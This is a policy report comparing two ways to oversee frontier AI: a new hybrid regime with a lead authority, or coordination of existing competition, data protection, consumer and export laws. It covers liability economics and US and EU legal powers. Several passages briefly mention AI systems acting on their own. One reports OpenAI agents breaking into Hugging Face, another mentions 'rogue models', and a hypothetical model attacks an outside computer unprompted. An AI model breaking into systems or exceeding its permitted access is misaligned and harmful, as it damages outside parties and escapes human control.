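# Overseeing Frontier AI: A New Hybrid Regime or Coordinated Existing Laws?

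## The two options and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering medical questions, without separate training for each. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models. A model that counted as frontier a year ago may no longer count today because newer models are more capable.

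In late 2026, frontier AI systems can finish long pieces of technical work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. Governments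 want oversight because systems this capable could do serious damage, either through misuse or by acting on their own. Chee, Koh and Lee (2026), in *Global tug of war over AI rules*, link the sharper debate of September 2026 to revelations of rogue models and to high-profile resignations. In June, the US Commerce Department had already cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, see that episode as a quick fix by a government that lacked a suitable law.

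### Three designs

A government in this position can write a new law or work with the laws it has. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* leaves British lawmakers with much the same choice between creating an independent frontier regulator and widening the responsibilities of existing bodies. A new law can either stand alone or be tied to existing ones, so there are three possible designs.

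Coordinating existing laws leaves current authorities in charge. They consult one another, share information and publish joint guidance. This requires no new legislation. Existing laws already cover a good deal of AI misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material as examples of uses that are illegal today.

The same Carnegie text nevertheless proposes a bespoke law, meaning one written for a single technology or group of companies, with its own duties and usually its own enforcer. The law would cover large AI developers as companies, regardless of which models they build or how people use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would instead tie the rules to computing power. Only developers who submitted to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and access to the newest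 chips could depend on taking part. The proposal does not cover copyright, liability or antitrust law. California, New York and Illinois already have bespoke frontier laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A hybrid regime adds a few AI-specific duties and a lead authority to the existing laws, with rules on how they fit together. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) sketched a similar regime for Britain that would keep the country's data protection and equality laws, its AI Safety Institute and developers' voluntary commitments, and combine them in one framework with new powers, money and statutory backing for regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) also recommends tailored rules for frontier developers to complement rules on particular uses of AI.

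In this report, a hybrid regime always means the combination of new AI duties, a lead authority and existing laws. The word "hybrid" has other meanings in the literature. *From Competition Law to Platform Regulation* (Podszun, 2023) mentions the view that the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest digital platforms, is a hybrid because it mixes competition law with regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) uses the word for a scheme in which private bodies under government supervision would certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

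The main comparison is between that hybrid and coordination. A purely standalone regime is more common in proposals than in practice, because a new frontier statute does not repeal data protection or competition law. Both sets of rules then apply to the same company, and the standalone design has no agreed way to handle cases where they overlap.

### The laws involved

Competition law, or antitrust, exists to keep markets working. In the EU, the European Commission and national competition authorities enforce it. They can step in when a dominant company abuses its position, when companies agree to restrict competition, or when a merger threatens competition. A dominant company has a special responsibility not to abuse its power, but dominance itself is not illegal, as the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) stresses in announcing a fine on Google.

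Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations of any size that process personal data, and national data protection authorities enforce it. It covers AI developers when training data, prompts or outputs contain information about identifiable people.

Consumer law protects buyers from deception and unfair treatment. A business triggers it by how it treats its customers, for instance by making a false claim about what a product can do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The same section of the statute also bans unfair methods of competition. In Europe, national authorities and courts do most of the enforcement.

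The DMA aims to make digital markets fair and realistic for newcomers to enter. The Commission enforces it. A company's duties begin once the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper, meaning that businesses depend on its service to reach users, and no one has to prove that the company abused its market position.

The EU AI Act is a product-safety law that also protects fundamental rights. It sets duties by level of risk, and *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) counts four levels. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The duties arise when a company puts a system or model on the EU market. Extra duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

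Whether a law is bespoke depends on the technology in question. The DMA is a bespoke law for platforms but an existing law for AI. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, officials already apply the DMA's obligations to AI services.

### Ex ante and ex post

Lawyers often sort these laws by timing. Ex ante rules set duties before harm occurs, while ex post rules address conduct after the event. The DMA is usually classed as ex ante and competition law as ex post. For example, EU competition law contains only a general ban on abusing a dominant position, and the Commission needed years of investigation to establish that Google had done so by favouring its own shopping service in search results. The DMA specifically forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services above similar ones from other companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) interprets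 such duties as a judgment that authorities cannot deal with some platform power only after the harm has occurred.

Podszun rightly regards the contrast as very stylised. Competition law also binds companies from the first day, though its broad wording makes it harder for them to know what compliance requires. Under both kinds of law, an agency often checks afterwards what happened. Existing law also contains many ex ante elements. Merger control applies before a deal closes, and the GDPR requires an impact assessment before some risky uses of data. A preference for ex ante rules may therefore support a new AI law, but only if no existing ex ante duty covers the danger in question.

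### Gaps, conflicts and speed

A gap is a risk or type of conduct that no authority has the legal power to address. A hole in one provision is a gap only if nothing else fills it, so it is easy to declare one too early. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the break-in would not trigger the Act's duty to report serious incidents with AI systems, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and "serious harm to property" appears to mean damage to physical objects. However, the Commission has acknowledged the mismatch in guidelines on its separate rules for AI models, and computer crime laws also exist. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about South Korea, where someone who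 read only the AI statute would miss protections in the general data protection law.

A conflict arises when two laws or authorities make incompatible demands, or reach opposite findings, on the same conduct. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter frontier developers from doing joint research that might make their models safer. This deterrent would become a conflict if a safety law required developers to share information that a competition authority forbade them to share. A conflict can also arise without two statutes. Podszun describes how national competition authorities in Europe reached different decisions on the clauses by which Booking.com stopped hotels from offering better terms elsewhere.

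Enforcement speed takes more care to compare, because a case can have more than one end point. In Google Shopping, the competition case behind the self-preferencing example, the possible end points were years apart. The Commission opened formal proceedings in November 2010 (European Sources Online, 2017). In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and gave the company 90 days to stop. Google told Euronews (2024) that it made changes in 2017 to comply. It also appealed twice, and the litigation ended in 2024 when the Court of Justice upheld the fine (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024).

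| What the clock measures | Date reached | Time since November 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | 27 June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
| Changed conduct | about September 2017, the deadline in the order | 6 years 10 months |
| Final judgment | 10 September 2024 | 13 years 10 months |

Google Shopping took almost fourteen years to reach a final judgment, but the order was enforceable from 2017 and the appeals did not suspend it. Counting only to the first decision can make enforcement look faster than it was, because courts sometimes overturn an authority's decisions. Podszun cites the Commission's Intel and Qualcomm decisions, which the EU's General Court overturned. Even in Google Shopping, that court struck out the finding on one of the markets.

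Changed conduct matters most to the people a law protects, and it is the hardest of the three to put a date on. The 2017 date rests on Google's account, and Podszun reports wide criticism that the remedy had very little impact or even left Google better off. Google had begun the practice in Germany and the United Kingdom in January 2008, almost three years before the proceedings opened, and the damage continued while they ran. The European Commission found sudden drops in traffic of up to 92% at certain rival sites in Germany, and competitors that regained some of it never regained it all. EU law allows interim measures, orders that bind a company during an investigation, but Podszun notes that authorities rarely use them.

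Governments can apply existing law quickly, even though one notorious case was slow. The American government relied on existing law to restrict Anthropic's models, and it imposed and lifted the restriction within weeks.

### Why platforms serve as evidence, and where the comparison fails

Much of the evidence on gaps, conflicts and speed comes from digital platforms, because laws written for frontier AI are too new to have much enforcement history. The EU has tried both approaches on platforms, often for the same companies and the same conduct. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) traces most of the DMA's obligations to earlier antitrust cases. Few comparisons in regulation are closer to a controlled one, but it is imperfect because the DMA's drafters could learn from the cases that had gone badly.

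The two industries also resemble each other in ways that matter for the design of rules. A few companies lead each one. The European Commission expected the DMA to cover no more than 10 to 20 companies, and Podszun explains that the fewer companies a law addresses, the more specific its duties can be. In frontier AI, only a few developers can afford the largest training runs. Some companies also operate in both industries. Google is a gatekeeper and a frontier developer, and the Commission has opened DMA proceedings on AI services' access to Google's operating system and search data.

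The comparison has at least two serious limits. The first is that the harms differ in kind. Google's rivals lost traffic over years, some of it permanently, but a court can order damages for that loss. Safety researchers fear that a frontier system could quickly cause a catastrophe that no later judgment could repair. The likelihood of this is disputed. But if the fear is even partly justified, an authority that acts after the event has failed, however fast it moves, and even a platform case that counts as quick may be far too slow a model for AI.

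The other limit is that the regulated capability changes within months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, with estimated time horizons of about five and about twelve hours. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra does not take it literally. The trend is firmer, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase over a one-year investigation. Google's shopping results raised much the same legal question in 2017 as in 2008, but a case about a frontier model could end with an order about a system its developer has already replaced.

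These limits affect the three tests differently. Evidence on conflicts should carry over to AI fairly well, because it concerns how authorities with overlapping powers deal with one another, which depends little on the technology. Platform cases show how long investigations and appeals take, but not whether that is fast enough to act against a dangerous model. The platform record helps least with gaps, because competition law and the DMA address market power, and a small company without any could still release a dangerous model.

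## What theory predicts and who argues for each option

Two bodies of theory are relevant to the choice between a new law and existing ones. Economists have asked whether the threat of paying damages makes companies careful enough, or whether the state must also require precautions in advance. Administrative lawyers and political scientists have asked what happens when several authorities share responsibility for one problem. Most of this work predates frontier AI, but it gives reasons to expect particular gaps, conflicts and delays.

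### Damages or safety rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability, which makes a company pay for harm after causing it, with safety regulation, which requires prescribed precautions whether or not harm follows. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that determine which better controls dangerous activities: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

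*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models this argument mathematically. Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society is best off when the company minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company that faces only liability minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets, the most it can pay. The two sums are equal only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company treats the harm as smaller than it is and takes too little care.

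A frontier developer might consider a $50 million precaution, such as longer testing before release, that would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million, an $80 million benefit to society that exceeds the cost. But if the developer has only $3 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected payout would fall only from $30 million to $6 million. That $24 million saving is less than the cost of the precaution, so liability alone would not induce the developer to take it.

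| Company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Company's expected saving | Does it spend the $50 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 billion | 100% | $24 million | No |
| $6.25 billion | 100% | $50 million | Indifferent |
| $10 billion or more | 100% | $80 million | Yes |
| $10 billion or more | 50% | $40 million | No |

Wealth therefore solves only part of the problem. A developer as rich as Google could pay $10 billion, but it would still skip the precaution if it had an even chance of escaping a lawsuit. Such odds are plausible for AI. When a criminal uses a model to write malicious code, the developer contributes to the harm only indirectly, and investigators may never learn which model was involved. Shavell notes that victims of pollution often do not sue because the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. The harm from a fraud that used AI to take a little from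 everyone would also be thinly spread.

Compulsory insurance could help when a company lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause, because the company would pay for the expected harm through its premiums. It would improve precautions only if insurers could observe them and set premiums accordingly, which is difficult for accidents with no claims history.

Developers know more than governments about the risks of their models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that outside researchers cannot reproduce the largest models, and that governments know mostly what companies choose to disclose. This favours liability, since a company can fit its precautions to its own model. But developers do not understand their models well, and a company that underestimates a risk will take too little care even if a lawsuit is certain. Shavell extended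 his theoretical model to cases where the authority knows something about the risk that companies do not, and the case for regulation is stronger there. An authority that saw every developer's test results might have such knowledge, but it would first need the power to demand those results.

Liability generally costs less to run than regulation, because courts get involved only when harm occurs, while a regulator needs staff every year. The difference matters less for frontier AI than for most industries because there are so few companies to supervise. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Supervising them costs little compared with a $10 billion accident, although qualified staff may be hard to find.

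Regulation also has a weakness, because an authority that cannot observe each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, the best such standard suits the average risk. If the authority required the $50 million precaution from a developer whose system could do at most $1 billion of damage, the developer would spend that money to prevent only $8 million of expected harm.

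Neither liability nor regulation is always better, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, calls their joint use "generally socially advantageous". The working paper's numerical example shows why. The possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and without liability, a regulator would do best to require companies to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the regulator can lower the requirement to $70, because liability leads most companies to spend more than that anyway. If companies have only $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, the requirement has to stay at $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

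For frontier AI, the right mix therefore depends on the size of the harm. A modest legal minimum backed by lawsuits should work for accidents that developers can pay for and victims can trace. For a catastrophe, the safety standard has to be as strict as if nobody could sue. The probabilities in the developer example are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for AI catastrophes. But whatever the probabilities, a company that can lose at most $3 billion will undervalue any precaution against a larger harm.

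Shavell's analysis does not settle who should set and enforce the standard. A law written for frontier AI could contain such a standard, but so could an existing law on product safety or data protection. The choice between a hybrid regime and coordination also depends on how authorities behave when they share responsibility for the same field.

### When authorities share a field

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, found overlapping or divided powers in almost every area of American regulation. Fifteen federal agencies play a part in food safety, for example. They argue that this arrangement can be useful as well as wasteful, because separate agencies bring different expertise and each can protect the public if another fails.

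A second authority can greatly reduce the risk that no one acts. Suppose each authority has a 60% chance of acting on a dangerous AI system. A single authority would fail to act 40% of the time, but two that decide independently would both fail to act only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). This benefit disappears if both have to agree, because they would then act only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Power lines across federal land can face this problem, since they may need approval from several agencies, any of which can block them.

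It is a strong assumption that the two authorities would fail independently. Engineers also use backups, but *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, explains that adding more backups cannot push the failure rate below the rate of events that disable every component at once. Regulators of frontier AI share a common cause of failure because they all depend on what developers disclose. If a developer's failure to disclose left both authorities unable to act in 30% of cases, they would fail together at least 30% of the time.

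Authorities also watch one another, and each may leave a difficult case to the other. Suppose this lowers each authority's chance of acting from 60% to 30%. The chance that neither acts is then 49%, compared with 40% for a single authority that knows it is alone. Two authorities are more reliable than one only if each still has more than about a 37% chance of acting. *Redundancy and Reliability* derives a general version of this result, in which free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, reached a similar conclusion for government agencies, but also found that a second agency can help when the agencies' aims differ from those of the politicians who set them up. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security force to test three proposed reasons why extra guards can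 reduce security, namely shared errors, shirking and overcompensation. The simulation supported two of the three.

Regulators can leave a harm unaddressed without deliberately shirking. Legal scholar Buzbee describes a "regulatory commons", in which many regulators could address a harm but none has primary responsibility. People who want action do not know which regulator to press, so each hears only a fraction of the demand, and none expects blame for doing nothing. Buzbee expects regulation in such fields to be intermittent, sometimes stringent, and often passed after a crisis.

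An agency may also deny that it has a power. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, recalls that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted it had no authority over greenhouse gases, a position the Supreme Court rejected in 2007. The law had no gap in the sense used here, but while the EPA held that view, the effect was the same as if it had.

Coordination is the usual remedy, but it takes time and staff. Freeman and Rossi describe tools including optional consultation, written agreements, joint rules and a veto for one agency over another. More binding consultation tends to require more resources. The effort can be worthwhile, as it was when the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote a joint rule for vehicle emissions and fuel economy. The agencies pooled their data, revised their methods and agreed early on how both would treat compliance, so carmakers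 had one harmonised set of standards.

Agencies do not always want to cooperate, and companies can take advantage of that. By some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned to sympathetic regulators to counter a more aggressive one. Freeman and Rossi think that agencies that refuse to work together need a procedure for resolving disputes or a strong central decision-maker. The lead authority in a hybrid regime does much the same job, so coordination and a hybrid regime are more similar on this point than they seem.

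### Five proposals

Proposals for frontier AI range from no new AI law at all to a new government department. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that generally applicable law can deal with many of the risks. Laws against fraud or discrimination target a harm, whatever the technology, so they remain useful when the technology changes. Courts did not need an AI statute to punish lawyers who filed briefs containing cases that AI had made up. Cato concedes that old rules can fit badly and that overzealous agencies could block useful products. It suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator suspends some rules for a limited time to learn whether they still make sense.

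The lawyers' case involves a familiar harm, an obvious culprit and a penalty that the culprit can pay. Shavell would also rely on liability under those conditions, but any of them could be missing in a $10 billion accident. A defender of general law can answer that regulators know too little about such accidents to write good rules against them, and that legislators can update general laws as problems appear. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards but a poor one against a duty to disclose test results, which would give regulators some of the knowledge they lack.

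Alex Engler, a policy researcher, would keep existing agencies in charge but give them new powers to investigate algorithms and to write rules for the most consequential ones in their fields. This option is attractive because the agencies already have relevant expertise, such as a financial regulator's knowledge of lending or a medical regulator's knowledge of clinical trials.

Frontier models are difficult to regulate by field because the same model may give loan advice, summarise patient records and help someone search for weaknesses in a power grid. Hadfield compares them to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through rules for the appliances that run on it. Supporters of stronger existing agencies can respond that one of these agencies could take charge of the models themselves, and that it could start sooner than a new agency because it already has staff and legal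 powers. But this would mean accepting a lead authority with AI-specific duties to enforce, which is most of what a hybrid regime involves.

The Carnegie Endowment proposal would create a bespoke regime from the start, regulating large developers as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan direct much of their argument against rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That month, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which were trained to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

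They suggest triggering oversight based on a company's annual spending on AI research or compute. An authority could then examine matters that have little to do with any one model, such as how a company handles its algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. The main purpose, at least for now, would be to give the public and policymakers better evidence about the risks.

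A spending trigger misses small companies, which catch up quickly. Ball's separate paper on private governance puts the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at around 400%. Combined with falling hardware costs, that makes an expensive capability about ten times cheaper within a year. Ball argues that watching the frontier still gives the state a preview of what many others will soon have. On those figures, the preview lasts about a year and would be of little use unless authorities with power over smaller companies and users were ready to act on it. Entity-based regulation therefore works better as part of a hybrid than alone.

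Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can keep up with AI by writing detailed rules. They also object to letting industry bodies write the standards, because decisions about acceptable risk belong with people who answer to voters. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, then licenses and audits private regulators. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, whereas Ball's certification scheme is opt-in. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to develop better and cheaper ways of testing AI. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that frontier regulation would cover.

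Companies that choose their own regulator may choose the most lenient one. Government audits are supposed to prevent this, and they might for ordinary harms, which can be counted. Hadfield and Clark, for example, mention the frequency of approved fraudulent transactions as one possible measure of success. The government can't count catastrophes that have never happened, so it would have to judge private regulators by their technical methods. Governments find that hard, which is why the scheme was proposed.

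The protection from lawsuits in Ball's scheme carries a further risk. It sets q, the probability of a lawsuit in Shavell's model, to zero for misuse by users, so safety depends on the certifier's standard alone. Under ordinary legal principles, a company that obeys the rules can still face a lawsuit. The protection is easiest to defend where liability is already weakest, because it gives up little if such lawsuits would rarely succeed anyway. A developer who opts in also accepts a heightened standard of care in return.

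Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest, with a September 2026 bill that would create a federal department for AI. A single department would remove much of the uncertainty in Buzbee's regulatory commons, because everyone would know where to complain and whom to blame for ignoring the complaint.

The creation of the Department of Homeland Security gives reason for caution about merging agencies. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, more than forty federal agencies shared the work of homeland security. Congress responded to the attacks by merging many of them into the new department. Freeman and Rossi attribute this to the sense of emergency at the time, and they report that disputes over jurisdiction persisted afterwards. A merger can leave such disputes to continue inside a single agency. Supporters of a department for AI can reply that it need not absorb any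 existing agency and could take on only work that no agency does now. A law creating such a department would be easier to pass, but the privacy, competition and consumer authorities would keep their powers, and there would be one more body to coordinate.

As a smaller first step, Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them and what risks they know of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. The registry could grow into a full agency if the disclosures showed a need for one.

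### Predictions the evidence can test

If Shavell's four factors are the right ones, liability for damages should deal adequately with harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to compensate, but fail with harms that are very large or untraceable. The gaps in the law on frontier AI should then be mostly in precautions before release, and less in misuse by identifiable people. If an existing law already required developers to take those precautions, the case for a new law specific to frontier AI would be considerably weaker.

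Theory offers arguments both for and against overlapping authorities, so the dates of real cases matter. If authorities act independently, a second one should sometimes take up conduct that the first has missed. If they wait for one another, we should see long periods when several could have acted and none did, followed by a rush of cases after a public scandal. An authority that opens a case only after another has finished may still add a remedy, but it offers little protection against the other failing to act.

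Contradictory decisions should be rarer where the law requires authorities to consult each other, or names one to settle disputes, than where cooperation is voluntary. Freeman and Rossi's account also implies that each required consent should delay the first decision. Companies can be expected to seek the most accommodating authority wherever they have a choice. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects strategic behaviour between countries as well, with governments having to weigh the risk that companies exploit differences in national rules against the risk of fragmented regulation.

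Specific ex ante duties should lead to faster first decisions than a general ban, because the authority has less to prove. They may do less to speed up changes in conduct, since a company can still dispute what compliance requires. If a bespoke law produced quick decisions but slow changes in conduct, its advantage over coordinating existing laws would be much smaller than the speed of its first decisions suggested.

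## What existing laws reach in frontier AI

Legal mapping is a direct way to test whether existing laws are enough. Researchers list the powers that authorities already have and ask which risks each power could address. Any risk that none of these powers could address is a possible gap.

The main weakness of legal mapping is that an authority may never use a power it has on paper. Legal maps include some readings of the law that no agency has tried and no court has accepted, so they show the most that existing law could do. A map's conclusions also depend on the question it starts from. In *Mapping Existing Laws to AI Outline*, the trade association ACT starts from uses of AI that worry policymakers, lists the American laws that apply to each, and concludes that those laws generally cover AI. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) describe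 more than 80 steps that the US government could take without Congress, many of them to protect workers and borrowers, but they have little doubt that these steps would be insufficient.

To compare the laws, suppose a developer with offices and customers in the United States and the EU finishes training a model in January. Tests show that the model is very good at breaking into computer systems. The developer uses it internally for six months to write code and speed up research, then releases it in July. During those months, a spy could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could attack an outside computer without being told to.

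### American powers over a developer

The most thorough survey of the American law that could apply to frontier AI is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 study by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI. They asked whether the government could use current law to track and license advanced AI chips, the creation of frontier models, and the release of those models. They deliberately included powers the government was unlikely to use, and rated in words how likely it was to use each one. They concluded that a robust regime "would almost certainly require new legislation".

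They put the Defense Production Act first. This Korean War statute lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has come to define broadly. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears to have relied on this section when it required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models. The reports had to cover training, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The developer in the example would probably have had to report its hacking tests while the model was still internal.

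Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against this use of the Act unconvincing but noted that it was unusual. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, while the order required continuing reports. President Trump later rescinded the order, which ended the reporting duty but left the government's power under section 705 in place.

Title I of the same Act is much more forceful. It lets the president prioritize government contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work over dangerous models. Bullock and colleagues considered this unlikely because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

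In February 2026, the Defense Secretary threatened to use the Act for almost the opposite purpose. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein thinks the threat probably referred to Title I, and describes its broader powers as largely untested. Courts are also sceptical when the government claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. The episode shows a danger in relying on such a general power for safety, since a government that can use it to impose a safety condition may also be able to use it to remove one.

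The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them that November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to a later version of the same briefing (2026). That month, President Trump said that the Act and other national security laws already gave the government enough power over AI threats. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that the Act would now expire in December.

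Section 708, which does not expire, protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The developer could use such an agreement to warn its rivals about the model's hacking ability or to pause work alongside them, but no company has to join one.

Export controls have changed the most since 2024. The Commerce Department requires licences to export certain goods, software and data, and "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, the department had used these controls mainly on chips. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, and an analysis in Lawfare describes it as the first use of export controls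 to restrict access to an AI model.

The letter is relevant to the example because it also covered internal use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. A similar letter in January could have denied the developer's foreign engineers access to the model, while their American colleagues could have kept using it.

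The legal basis for such a letter is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export law assumes an item moves between countries, but foreign customers use frontier models over the internet while the weights stay in the United States. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put model weights on the control list, but Trump rescinded it. Free speech law could also limit the controls. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software, and current rules generally exempt published software. Commerce therefore has a stronger case for restricting a secret model than one whose weights anyone can download.

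The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a business practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this general test to impose data security requirements on companies. Most of the resulting cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits, and in several the company had to delete models built on illegally collected data. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat the release of a carelessly developed model as unfair too, if courts agreed.

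The FTC's power to study an industry is more relevant to the six months of internal use. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets the agency demand confidential business information without alleging wrongdoing, so it could have asked the developer about the model in January. But Bullock and colleagues saw little sign that the agency wanted to take on AI safety, and commentators have called the FTC's ban on unfair practices an "awkward tool" for national security risks.

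The government can also attach conditions to its contracts. A standard clause could bar contractors from releasing any advanced model before an approved safety review. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up federal money, but the government might prevent this by forbidding its contractors to deal with companies that refused. In 2026, the government used its buying power for a purpose other than safety review, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company rejected the Pentagon's terms. Jones Walker calls the designation a procurement blacklist.

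The other powers in the study would do little about the example:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers dealings with foreigners. The government might use it to make foreign sales conditional on safety tests, but those sales would begin only in July.
- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments, so it would have no role unless a foreign investor wanted a stake in the developer.
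- The laws on biological and chemical weapons punish people who "knowingly" help to make them. Nobody has used these laws to stop the release of a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses.
- The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons data, which a hacking model might never produce.
- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close certain devices that emit radio waves in a national emergency. It might cover many data centres, but no president has used it.

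Copyright law can deter AI developers, but it doesn't target the dangers their models pose. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, so a developer that trained on 100,000 pirated books could in theory owe $15 billion. Liability on that scale might stop a company from training any model, but it would be just as large for a harmless model and would disappear if the developer paid for the books.

### Connecticut's map of its own laws

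In February 2026, when Connecticut had no general AI law, Attorney General William Tong published an 11-page memorandum on how the state's existing laws apply to AI. *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut Attorney General, 2026) presents it as guidance for consumers and businesses. Tong's office can enforce much of the law the memorandum describes, so there is less reason to worry that these powers will go unused.

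The memorandum matches four kinds of harm to four bodies of law. Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

- Civil rights law covers discrimination by AI in fields such as hiring, housing, insurance and lending. The attorney general can enforce federal anti-discrimination laws as well as the state's own.
- Privacy law limits the personal data a business can collect, and gives people rights over data that has gone into a model. Since July 2026, businesses have also had to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.
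- Consumer law covers misleading claims, such as an AI-written advertisement that misstates a product's quality or price.
- Antitrust law covers competitors that use AI to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids.

In consumer cases, these laws let the state demand documents, compel testimony and enter business premises. It can also seek up to $5,000 for each violation, and consumers who lose money can sue. A single fine would matter little to a frontier developer, but the total could be large if thousands of customers were affected.

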